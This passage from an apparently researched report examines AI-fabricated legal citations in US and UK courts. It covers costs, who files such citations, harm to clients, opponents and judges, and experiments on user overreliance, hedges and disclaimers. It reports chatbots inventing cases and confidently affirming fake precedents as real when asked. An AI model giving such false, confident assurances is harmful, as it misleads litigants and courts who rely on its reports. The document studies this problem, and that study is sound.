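At an assumed $500 an hour, these awards represent about 120 and 78 hours of work, roughly fourteen and nine times the 500 minutes used earlier to illustrate what an opponent and a court might lose. The 500-minute figure may be too low for bitterly contested cases, though these are exceptional awards that made the news.

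Such orders are an imperfect measure of harm, partly because they can cover work that was needed anyway. In December 2024 a New York state judge ordered the lawyer Adam Glassman to pay his opponents' fees for communications about his improper use of AI and for preparing a reply brief. The order, New York Courts' *Enterprise, Jennie et al vs. Shvo, Michael et al* (2024), cites the "extra work and expense" he caused. But his opponents would probably have written a reply even if all his cases had been real.

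Repayment orders also miss many losses. Somebody has to ask for the money, and Avianca did not in *Mata*, so this measure puts its loss at zero. An opponent without a lawyer may have spent many hours searching for a fake case but have no legal bill. Fines don't measure these losses either, because judges set them to deter misconduct.

These orders also do not pay for the judge's time. Lee Dunst, a federal magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist. He wrote in April 2025 that he had "no choice but to survey the case law" on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine point of procedure. That left him less time for everyone else waiting for a decision in his court.

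If each of the 2,334 listed cases cost other people $5,000, the total would be about $12 million. At $50,000 each, near the average of the Chicago and New York awards, it would be about $117 million. That is surely too high, because the list includes many single wrong citations and mild warnings. The true cost of the known cases is probably much closer to $12 million, which is little more than a third of the judgments in the Chicago lawsuit alone. On this evidence, the financial harm has been real but small for a technology with more than a billion users. Undetected cases could change that conclusion, especially if courts have decided any of them wrongly.

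### Who could supply better numbers

AI companies mostly publish measurements of their models, not of how people use the answers. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5 at its August 2025 launch as "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier models, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*. No developer appears to have published an estimate of how often its users cite invented cases in court.

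OpenAI could measure part of this without seeing court files. It could sample conversations in which users ask for precedents, look up every case in the replies and publish the share that do not exist. It would have to protect users' privacy, but the lookup requires only the citations. Liu and colleagues ask model providers to make monitoring legal hallucination rates a top priority, including in free versions.

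The companies that sell legal research tools have not been reliable sources either. Charlotin also tracks their marketing, and he thinks most of them made exaggerated claims about hallucination and later backtracked, at least implicitly (beSpacific, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* calls on Congress to require the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the federal judiciary's central agency, to report the sanctions and fee awards that judges impose over AI. It blames the "dearth of data" for an uneven response that has failed to stop the problem. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) attributes a similar proposal to Oliver Roberts.

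Mandatory reporting would produce a running count of cases that did not depend on one academic, and systematic figures on fee awards would improve the cost estimates. But the reporting would cover only federal courts, and it could miss many of the rulings Charlotin lists, depending on what counts as a sanction. In Ruohonen's analysis, about 28% of the incidents ended in a warning and only about 19% in a fine.

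To measure how often briefs contain fabricated citations, a court would have to check briefs that nobody has complained about. If 1 in 100 briefs contained one, a random sample of 1,000 would be expected to include about ten, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. That is precise enough to distinguish a minor problem from a serious one. With 20 citations per brief and five minutes for each, the work would take one clerk about ten months. A second sample from before 2022 would show how often lawyers made such errors on their own.

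## Who files invented citations and who is harmed

Most people whom American courts catch filing invented citations are representing themselves. They accounted for about 60% of the US incidents in Charlotin's database in early June 2026, and lawyers for about 40%, according to UNC Law Library. Invented citations also harm people who never used a chatbot, such as clients, opponents and anyone whose lawsuit depends on an order that a judge's staff drafted with AI.

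### Lawyers and people without one

The split between self-represented litigants and lawyers has hardly changed. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 160 American cases in the database that involved self-represented litigants and 114 that involved lawyers, or 58% and 42%. Over the next eight months the American total nearly quadrupled. The lawyers' share fell by only about two points, even though lawyers had by then had more than two years of publicity, ethics opinions and fines to learn from. Because the later figure is rounded, their share may not have fallen at all.

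Lawyers seem to account for a smaller share of these cases in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, and lists the other 18% as mixed or unclear. The first group includes lawyers who represent themselves. Some entries are hard to classify because an adviser prepared the papers for someone who otherwise had no representation. Almost half of the entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where people often appear without a lawyer, so the gap between the two countries may partly reflect which courts the lists cover.

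Neither split shows which group is more careless, as Matthew Lee himself warns. Comparing the groups also requires knowing how often each goes to court. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites figures showing that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented party, compared with about three-quarters of civil cases in state courts. If the 60–40 split held in both systems, and all the lawyers' fakes came from cases in which everyone had a lawyer, federal cases with a self-represented party would produce a listed incident about four times as often as other federal cases. In state courts, cases with a self-represented party would produce one only about half as often as other cases.

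The state figure is less reassuring than it looks because many state cases, such as undefended evictions, end before anyone cites a precedent, and when neither side has a lawyer, no one may check an invented case. Since about two-thirds of the American entries are federal, people without lawyers probably file fake citations more often than lawyers, though how much more often is unclear.

### Pfefferkorn's 114 cases

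To find out which lawyers were getting into trouble, Pfefferkorn downloaded the database on 9 October 2025 and kept the US cases in which a lawyer or paralegal was responsible. She removed a duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve self-represented people. That left 114 cases, from *Mata* to early October 2025. She read the court orders to see who had filed the material, then looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved several firms, so the total was 129 firms and government offices.

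| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 5 | 4% |
| Over 1,000 | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Lawyers working alone and firms of up to 25 lawyers make up 90% of the total. The plaintiff's side filed the invented citations in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. The remaining cases were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes. Five lawyers appear more than once and account for 12 of the 114 cases. One of them, who practised in family court, had four cases in 30 days.

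Only 34 of the cases identified an AI tool. ChatGPT appears in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five, Microsoft's Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and the Lexis tools in three each. These figures don't show which tools are more reliable, because far more people use ChatGPT than the others, and some lawyers used several tools at once. The database also includes lawyers who used paid legal research products. General chatbots were still the most common source in mid-2026, for lawyers and self-represented people alike, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

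The sample has some weaknesses, most of which Pfefferkorn points out. She sometimes guessed that a lawyer worked alone, for example because the lawyer had no website and the firm was called something like "Law Office of Jane Smith". She included cases in which AI was only suspected. She left out expert witnesses, which excluded a well-known incident in a lawsuit against Anthropic. These weaknesses probably don't change the main result, since she would have had to misjudge dozens of firms to bring the 90% figure down to an unremarkable level.

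### Whether small firms err more or only get caught more

The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of lawyers' court filings comes from small firms. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If they sign 90% of lawyers' filings, they file invented citations at the same rate as larger practices. If they sign 75%, their rate is three times as high, and if they sign 60%, it is six times as high.

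Official statistics can't settle this either. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) wrote in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that it collects data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, and knows "anecdotally" of judges taking action over the use of AI in court papers.

Small firms may also get caught more often. A small firm that sues a company often faces a larger defence firm, which has the databases and staff to look up every citation. This happened in *Mata*. The high share of plaintiffs' lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample fits this explanation, but plaintiffs' lawyers could also be overrepresented because they used ChatGPT more.

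On the other hand, a large firm has more chances to catch a fake before filing. The large-firm partner in Willison's 2023 anecdote noticed the junior lawyers' fake citations in time. A lawyer who works alone has no partner to check their work. So lawyers at large firms may be just as easily fooled and still file fewer fakes. Pfefferkorn also mentions heavy caseloads, illness and family responsibilities, which are harder to manage without colleagues.

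Small firms probably do file more fake citations per brief than large firms, because large firms usually face well-equipped opponents who would expose many of their mistakes. But large firms file them too. Pfefferkorn's list includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers, and Lou and Shin refer to hallucinations in filings by prominent firms as late as April 2026.

### Why self-represented people are exposed

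Self-represented people have even less protection than a lawyer practising alone. Judges have acknowledged that these litigants have no access to the commercial databases and often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Lou and Shin, both at Yale Law School, argue that self-represented people also get worse answers from chatbots.

A lawyer who consults a chatbot has usually already picked out the facts that matter and worked out what the court is being asked to decide. People without legal training tend to tell the whole story in the order it happened, with the important fact buried in the middle or missing. Lou and Shin cite research showing that language models become less accurate when given long requests with either problem. In one experiment, models that received incomplete requests filled in the missing facts without saying so and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. People without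 legal training may also start from a popular myth about the law. Lou and Shin cite no research on the effect of such myths, but think it plausible that they lead to more hallucinations.

A tenant who believes that no landlord may evict anyone in winter might ask a chatbot for cases that say so. A housing lawyer would know whether such a rule exists locally and, if it did not, would ask a different question. The tenant's request is the same kind that Schwartz made, but the tenant is less able to tell that something is wrong with the reply. Lou and Shin write that the people most likely to elicit an error are also the "least equipped to detect it".

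Their argument is plausible, but it is about language models in general. They present the link to legal hallucinations as an inference, and the studies they rely on mostly measured wrong answers rather than invented cases. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same chatbot the same dispute twice, once in a lawyer's words and once in a tenant's, and looking up every citation.

### The case for letting them use AI

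Judges could reduce the number of fakes by discouraging people without lawyers from using AI at all, as the federal court in Missouri did with its notice, but many of these people have no other help. About twenty million civil cases reach American state courts each year, and most involve someone without a lawyer. In New York, 98% of tenants facing eviction in 2013 had no lawyer. People without lawyers are disproportionately poor, and most cannot realistically hire one instead of using a chatbot.

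A chatbot can explain what a summons means, when a reply is due and which facts a judge will want to know without citing any precedent. Liu and colleagues cite a North Carolina bankruptcy ruling for the point that self-represented litigants stand to gain most from what AI can do for access to justice. But they also quote a Virginia court, which said AI increases these litigants' "ability to draft voluminous pleadings". That makes invented law more likely to appear in the pleadings, which someone else then has to read.

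Lou and Shin are sceptical that better models will help as much as their developers suggest. The standard legal benchmarks use questions that experts have tidied up, so they measure how useful a model is to a lawyer. A model could improve on all of these tests while tenants got no better answers. If so, AI would widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without them. A fake citation can also cause someone to lose a case that had merit.

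This is a good reason to doubt large claims about access to justice, but a weak reason for a ban. A tenant who uses a chatbot badly may still be better off than one who misses the deadline for replying. The tenant can also do without the invented precedents more easily than any other part of the draft. A court that wants fewer fake citations can ask people to look up every case they cite, or to leave precedents out, and still let them use a chatbot for the rest of the draft.

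Looking up a case is easier in some countries than in others. In Canada, the law societies that regulate lawyers fund CanLII, a non-profit website that publishes court decisions for free. An American without a subscription can use CourtListener, but it has gaps, so a failed search does not prove that a case is fake. Liu and colleagues argue that better public access to legal data would reduce the burden on American courts. But better access would help only people who think to check.

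### Clients and opponents

The Georgia divorce case shows how one set of fake citations can harm a client, an opponent and a court. After the trial court issued a final decree, Nimat Shahid asked it to reopen the case, arguing that her husband, Sufyan Esaam, should not have been allowed to notify her of the lawsuit by publishing a notice. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge, which is common in state courts.

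Shahid had to appeal to get the order cancelled. On 30 June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled it and sent the case back for a new hearing (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*). The court also fined Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, $2,500, the maximum its rules allow. Esaam lost his earlier win because of the fake citations. He may win again at the new hearing, but he has to argue the point a second time.

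Clients can also lose their lawyers. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding fictitious cases and holdings in three of his filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* describes a Mississippi lawsuit over a lawyer's fees in which both sides filed briefs with AI errors and the judge removed all four lawyers. Their clients then had to find replacements, who would need time to learn the case. Such orders protect the court, but they also punish clients who may never have seen the brief.

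Opponents mostly lose time. Avianca's lawyers looked for seven decisions that no court had made. In the Massachusetts case, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 toward the other side's legal costs, so his opponents should recover some of what they spent. But invented citations also deprive the other side of the chance to respond appropriately, as FMG Law observes in a note on *Shahid*, and money does not easily replace that. A lawyer can answer a real precedent by showing that its facts were different or that a higher court has since overruled it, but an invented one has no facts or later history.

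### Fakes in judges' own orders

In Georgia, the judge took the invented citations from a lawyer. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders containing errors that came from their own staff.

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a lawsuit against a drug company after the defence pointed out mistakes in it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that the decision quoted statements the defendants had not made, attributed words to earlier rulings that do not contain them, and said some motions to dismiss had failed when they had succeeded. The decision misrepresented real cases rather than citing invented ones. Neals later wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and that his office had released a draft by mistake, according to a Reuters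 report carried by TribLive.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, made stranger errors with larger consequences. On 20 July 2025 he temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the lawsuit and attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain. It also cited declarations from four people who, the appeal court said, "may not even exist". *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes what happened next.

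The state's lawyers reported the problems two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one backdated to 20 July and removed the original from the public record. He called the mistakes "clerical". The corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation in July 2025. In an October 2025 letter, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, and that the draft had not gone through the usual review.

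On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after the first order, and gave the lawsuit to another judge. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the law "can be enforced again while the case proceeds". The teachers, professors, students and parents who had sued lost the protection they had won, although nobody accused them of filing anything false. They might have lost it anyway, because the appeals court also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents.

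An invented citation in a court order is more dangerous than one in a brief because people have to obey the order and have less reason to doubt its citations. Somebody noticed in all three cases, but the losing sides in the two federal lawsuits had well-staffed lawyers, and Shahid had to appeal. A self-represented litigant who loses because of an invented precedent may never look it up. The consequences for the author also differ, as the Fifth Circuit did not sanction Judge Wingate.

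### Prosecutors and an imaginary case

Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in the database in October 2025. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions, cited non-existent cases in the High Court twice in 2026.

In the first incident, the CPS cited two fake cases in its written submissions for an extradition appeal, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). The CPS admitted in July that AI had produced them. The errors came to light before the hearing, and the judge said they had not affected the outcome.

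The second incident is harder to classify. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a challenge to the decision to keep prosecuting a boy for a serious offence he allegedly committed at age 11. In the written record of that decision, a senior prosecutor referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which does not exist. She told the court in October 2026 that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles she had listed either, and asked to add the point to their challenge.

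The judges called the prosecutor's explanation of the error "unsatisfactory" but said it made no difference. The issue was whether the principles were wrong in law, and the judges had already rejected the criticisms of them. They did not say how *R v J* had got into the record. An AI may have invented it, or a prosecutor may have misremembered a name and a date, as people did before chatbots.

Whatever its origin, the mistaken citation of *R v J* appeared in a prosecutor's reasons for continuing a criminal case against a child, not in a brief. The High Court examined those reasons only because the child's side went to court. Most people facing prosecution never have a judge review the decision to charge them in this way, so similar errors could easily go unnoticed.

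### Groups the early warnings left out

Before and around the time of *Mata*, researchers who warned about false answers were thinking mainly of the user. Weidinger and colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-4 system card both described people who could not spot a model's mistakes, which fits self-represented litigants well. But neither described anyone taking a false answer to court or singled out small law firms.

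People who never used the tool got much less attention. Raji and colleagues came closest to addressing them in 2022, when they discussed the right to sue over a defective product that someone else bought, but they were not writing about invented precedents. Judge Castel named clients, opponents and courts as victims in the *Mata* ruling, after they had already been harmed. He did not mention judges issuing rulings with invented citations, which happened two years later.

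Some of these gaps could easily have been filled without a release. Anyone who knows how lawsuits work could have predicted in 2022 that opposing lawyers would waste time looking for invented cases, because checking the other side's citations is part of their job. It was harder to predict who would file them, particularly the large share of lawyers who work alone. The errors in judges' orders would have been harder still to find in advance. A test in which lawyers gave their drafts to reviewers would have missed the errors in Neals's and Wingate's orders, because those started with an intern and a clerk in the judges' own offices.

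## Why users trusted the output and whether warnings help

The harm in *Mata* required both a model's error and a user's failure to check, so asking which one caused it is not very useful. The claim that overreliance did more damage than the model's error makes more sense as a claim about who could have acted differently. In early 2023 nobody knew how to train a chatbot never to invent cases, but any user could have looked them up.

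Judges and legal publishers often blame invented citations on lawyers who failed to check them. When Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the Mississippi fee dispute, she blamed their "practice of blindly relying on technology", according to the law firm Steptoe. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, calls such errors "easily avoidable" for lawyers who understand the tools and verify the results. The company sells AI research tools, so it has a commercial interest in saying so. Whether the errors were easily avoidable depends on why people did not check and whether anything would have made them do so.

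### What lawyers told the courts

The best collection of explanations is 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, from September 2025. The reporters started from Charlotin's database and obtained court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised.

The lawyers most often blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals, who was handling one for free, paid a freelance paralegal to help write the brief and filed it without reviewing the authorities. An Arizona lawyer whose brief cited mostly fabricated, misleading or unsupported authorities had relied on the "professionalism and prior performance" of the person who wrote it. A Texas lawyer who still uses a dictation phone learned only afterwards that his law clerk had drafted a response with AI.

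These lawyers trusted a person rather than a chatbot. Someone else had relied on the AI before the draft reached them, so a warning on the chatbot's screen could not have reached them. They may not have known that the draft contained AI output.

Other lawyers blamed lack of time. One in Indiana had three days to file. A team in Michigan said it normally verified everything, but lost its internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline while assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits. Liu and colleagues cite similar pleas from New York, Kansas and New Mexico. A deadline explains why a lawyer skipped the check, but it doesn't show that the lawyer believed the citations were sound, since busy lawyers also sign human colleagues' drafts without reading them closely.

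Some lawyers said they did not know that AI invents cases. In September 2025, more than two years after the *Mata* ruling, an appeals court fined a California lawyer $10,000. He had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and said he had been unaware that such tools often fabricate legal sources. A lawyer in South Carolina admitted to haste and "a naïve understanding of the technology".

Other lawyers trusted a familiar brand. A Louisiana lawyer said she had mistakenly verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted product, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. She could not show the court her research history, so her account is hard to confirm. A Washington lawyer had used Westlaw for twenty years before switching to an AI product from Lexis. The product had never given him trouble, and he "failed to heed the warning provided by Lexis" to check its citations.

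A few people did check their citations, but they did so by asking the chatbot. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the "Varghese" case was real, and Rahman, the English barrister, consulted it again over lunch after judges questioned his citation.

All these explanations are also pleas for leniency. Most of the lawyers were answering an order that threatened them with a penalty, which gave them a reason to blame ignorance or illness rather than indifference. One New York lawyer blamed vertigo and also malware, which he said had changed the cases in his filing. A Hawaii lawyer told the reporters that nearly every lawyer uses AI and that it is a problem only for those who get caught. The collection leaves out lawyers who never explained themselves, so it shows what kinds of excuses lawyers make but not how common each cause is.

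Knowing about hallucination does not always stop lawyers from filing invented material. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes Richard Rollo, a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its test of an AI search tool. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo used the tool on a brief, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. It attributed invented quotations to real cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not order more training, because Rollo had already completed several courses and helped to run the firm's own.

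### Judging an answer by how it reads

People without lawyers seldom have to explain themselves so fully in court, but some describe their experiences online. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analyses 153 accounts on Reddit of using AI for a legal problem. A minority of people had checked the advice by comparing several models, and some had asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts mentioned no check. The researchers conclude that people acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them.

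This evidence is only suggestive, because people telling a story may leave out a dull step such as looking up a case. The accounts also cover legal advice in general, not just citations. Invented cases are also attractive because they often favour the person who asked, as the New York State Bar Association points out. A litigant who has found a helpful precedent has little wish to discover that it is fake.

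Experiments outside law suggest that people are poor at spotting a wrong answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model was to have answered trivia and multiple-choice exam questions correctly. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions alone.

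The researchers measured how often people had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgment 100%. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey. Among the other participants, longer explanations raised confidence without making people any better at telling right from wrong.

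The experiment tested only how people judge an answer by reading it, because the researchers told participants not to look up the trivia questions. Lawyers can look up a case, so the results apply best to the moment when they decide whether a citation needs checking. An invented opinion several pages long, like "Varghese", may then seem more trustworthy than a bare citation, though its length doesn't make the case any more likely to be real.

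### What happens when a model says it is unsure

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 American online workers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. In two of the AI groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in impersonal words such as "It's unclear, but".

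| What participants saw | Correct final answers when the AI was right | Correct final answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |

When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people were about half as accurate as they were with no AI. First-person hedges recovered a little under half of that loss. Overall, they did not seem to reduce accuracy on questions the AI answered correctly, but people did worse when a particular correct answer was hedged. In the impersonal version, when the AI was correct, people got 95% of questions right if its answer was unhedged and 83% if it was hedged. The researchers had planned the main analysis in advance, but this breakdown was exploratory.

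Access to AI also changed how people searched. Participants without it reported using their own internet search for about 93% of their answers, against 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. Many in the second group said they had relied on the links in the AI's answer instead. People in the AI groups reported reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. A lawyer who sincerely claims to have checked a citation could be making the same mistake.

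The wording of a hedge greatly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". ChatGPT's confident replies to Schwartz were therefore the kind people are most likely to trust, at least when answering test questions.

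Hedges are most useful when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues placed theirs at random. Steyvers and colleagues simulated better-matched hedges by selecting responses whose wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. People shown these responses were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the expertise to replace it with a better one. A lawyer who doubts a citation, by contrast, can look it up or leave it out.

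### Disclaimers and other warnings

A disclaimer is cruder than a hedge because it is the same for every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer in a randomised experiment with 400 people, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw advice with uncertain words highlighted or advice without the direct answer.

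Of these measures, only the disclaimer helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the LSAT questions. In general, the measures made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. The LSAT questions are limited evidence about lawyers because they test reasoning, not legal knowledge. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks that participants could not solve with a search engine, whereas checking a citation is almost entirely a matter of searching. Participants who had to answer first could compare their own answers with the AI's, but Schwartz had no cases of his own to compare with ChatGPT's.

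A more specific warning worked in an experiment closer to legal research. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes how researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then did both kinds of task under time pressure. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. Checking a summary resembles checking whether a real case supports an argument, so this experiment is the best experimental reason to think that a notice about invented cases would have led some users to look them up.

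Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or printing it in bold, and reported that some people took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The result deserves little weight because only 52 people took part, and they rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

People also defer to AI when their mistakes have consequences. In an experiment at the Wharton School, which Scientific American also covers, researchers paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback after each item. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. A lawyer risks much more than a bonus but gets far worse feedback, because a judge may object to a fake citation months later, or nobody may notice it.

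No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned warnings to practising lawyers or judges preparing real court documents. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that legal professionals are particularly prone to overreliance because they see AI as fast and impartial. One example is a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. This is plausible, but one could equally argue that lawyers check more than other people because they are trained to distrust what the other side tells them. Rules that force the signer to check are also untested. According to Demir, California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their authorities exist, and Texas has proposed that signers vouch for them. LoDuca signed even though Rule 11 already attaches a similar promise to every signature.

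### Making the check easier

Another approach is to make the evidence easier to inspect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Visible contradictions in an explanation also made them less likely to accept a wrong answer.

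A fabricated citation defeats this protection because it looks like a source but refers to a case that doesn't exist. If a chatbot linked every case to the text of the opinion, users could inspect the opinion, and a missing link would be a warning.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from documents. People given AI-written explanations worked quickly but were less likely to detect errors. A user who asks ChatGPT whether the "Varghese" case is real is also relying on an AI-written explanation.

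The most relevant legal test concerns default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), researchers at Stanford built an assistant that flags problems in a case and supports each point with quotations from the filings. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those who used it were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster in reviewing the average requirement. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, and they were reviewing documents they already had, which is a different task from checking whether a cited precedent exists. Still, the study shows that people can work faster with AI without losing accuracy if the tool shows them where to look.

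### How a more accurate tool can lead to more filed fakes

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests for precedents, the better model led to more bad filings because its users checked less. The number of citations in each brief matters too. For one brief, the expected number of filed fakes is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *n* is the number of citations, *e* is the share that the tool invents and *c* is the share that the user checks. Suppose an early tool supplies 10 citations and invents 25% of them, and the user checks 80%. On average, 0.5 fakes remain. A better tool supplies 20 citations and invents only 5%, but the user trusts it and checks 20%. Now 0.8 fakes remain.

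These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that a check always catches a fake, that the user then removes it, and that users are no more likely to check fakes than real cases. A user who checks only the citations that look odd may do better or worse than the formula predicts. The last column of the table also assumes that errors and checks are independent from one citation to the next.

| Tool and user | Citations | Invented | Checked | Fakes filed per brief | Briefs with at least one fake |
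|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tool, careful user | 10 | 25% | 80% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Better tool, trusting user | 20 | 5% | 20% | 0.8 | 56% |
| Better tool, trusting user, no extra citations | 10 | 5% | 20% | 0.4 | 34% |
| Better tool, user checks half | 20 | 5% | 50% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Better tool, careful user | 20 | 5% | 80% | 0.2 | 18% |

With these numbers, the increase requires more citations per brief as well as less checking. If a brief had only 10 citations, the better tool would leave 0.5 fakes even if nobody checked anything, so it could never do worse than the early one. The trusting user files more fakes per brief, but they make up a smaller share of the citations, 4% instead of 5%.

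The increase is larger if people check either everything or nothing, which may be closer to how a hurried lawyer works. If 80% of the early tool's users check every citation and the rest check none, about 19% of briefs contain at least one fake, which is enough to get a lawyer into trouble. If only 20% of the better tool's users check every citation, about 51% of briefs do.

There is some evidence for both changes. Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations in each legal document and draw on less famous cases, which are harder to verify. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) cites earlier research in which the accuracy of AI advice strongly affected how trust developed over repeated legal decisions. Nobody seems to have measured what share of an AI tool's citations lawyers check, so the fall from 80% to 20% is a guess.

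Experience with a tool that invents fewer citations could easily lead users to check less. A user who looks up 2 citations at random has a 44% chance of finding a fake if the tool invents 25% of its citations, but only a 10% chance if it invents 5%. After several checks that turn up no fakes, the user may stop checking. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that such users "don't ever get to the ground truth".

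Encountering fabricated citations may also teach users to check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of Indian law students, those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had encountered none. This fits the argument that people learn to handle a flawed technology by using it. But students who check more also find more fakes, so the checking may have come first.

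The time AI saves on drafting also makes checking seem longer by comparison. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent, which retrieves legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students each did two tasks without AI and two with each tool. The six tasks included drafting a contract and a legal memo. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Vincent did this without adding hallucinations. If a gain of 100% came entirely from speed, a ten-hour brief would take five hours, and the 100 minutes estimated earlier for checking 20 cases would rise from a sixth of the drafting time to a third.

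In a later trial with about 100 law students, early use of AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% without harming their understanding of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The trial did not test warnings, but people rely on AI partly because it usually helps, so telling lawyers to distrust it altogether is unlikely to work.

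### How much of the harm belongs to users

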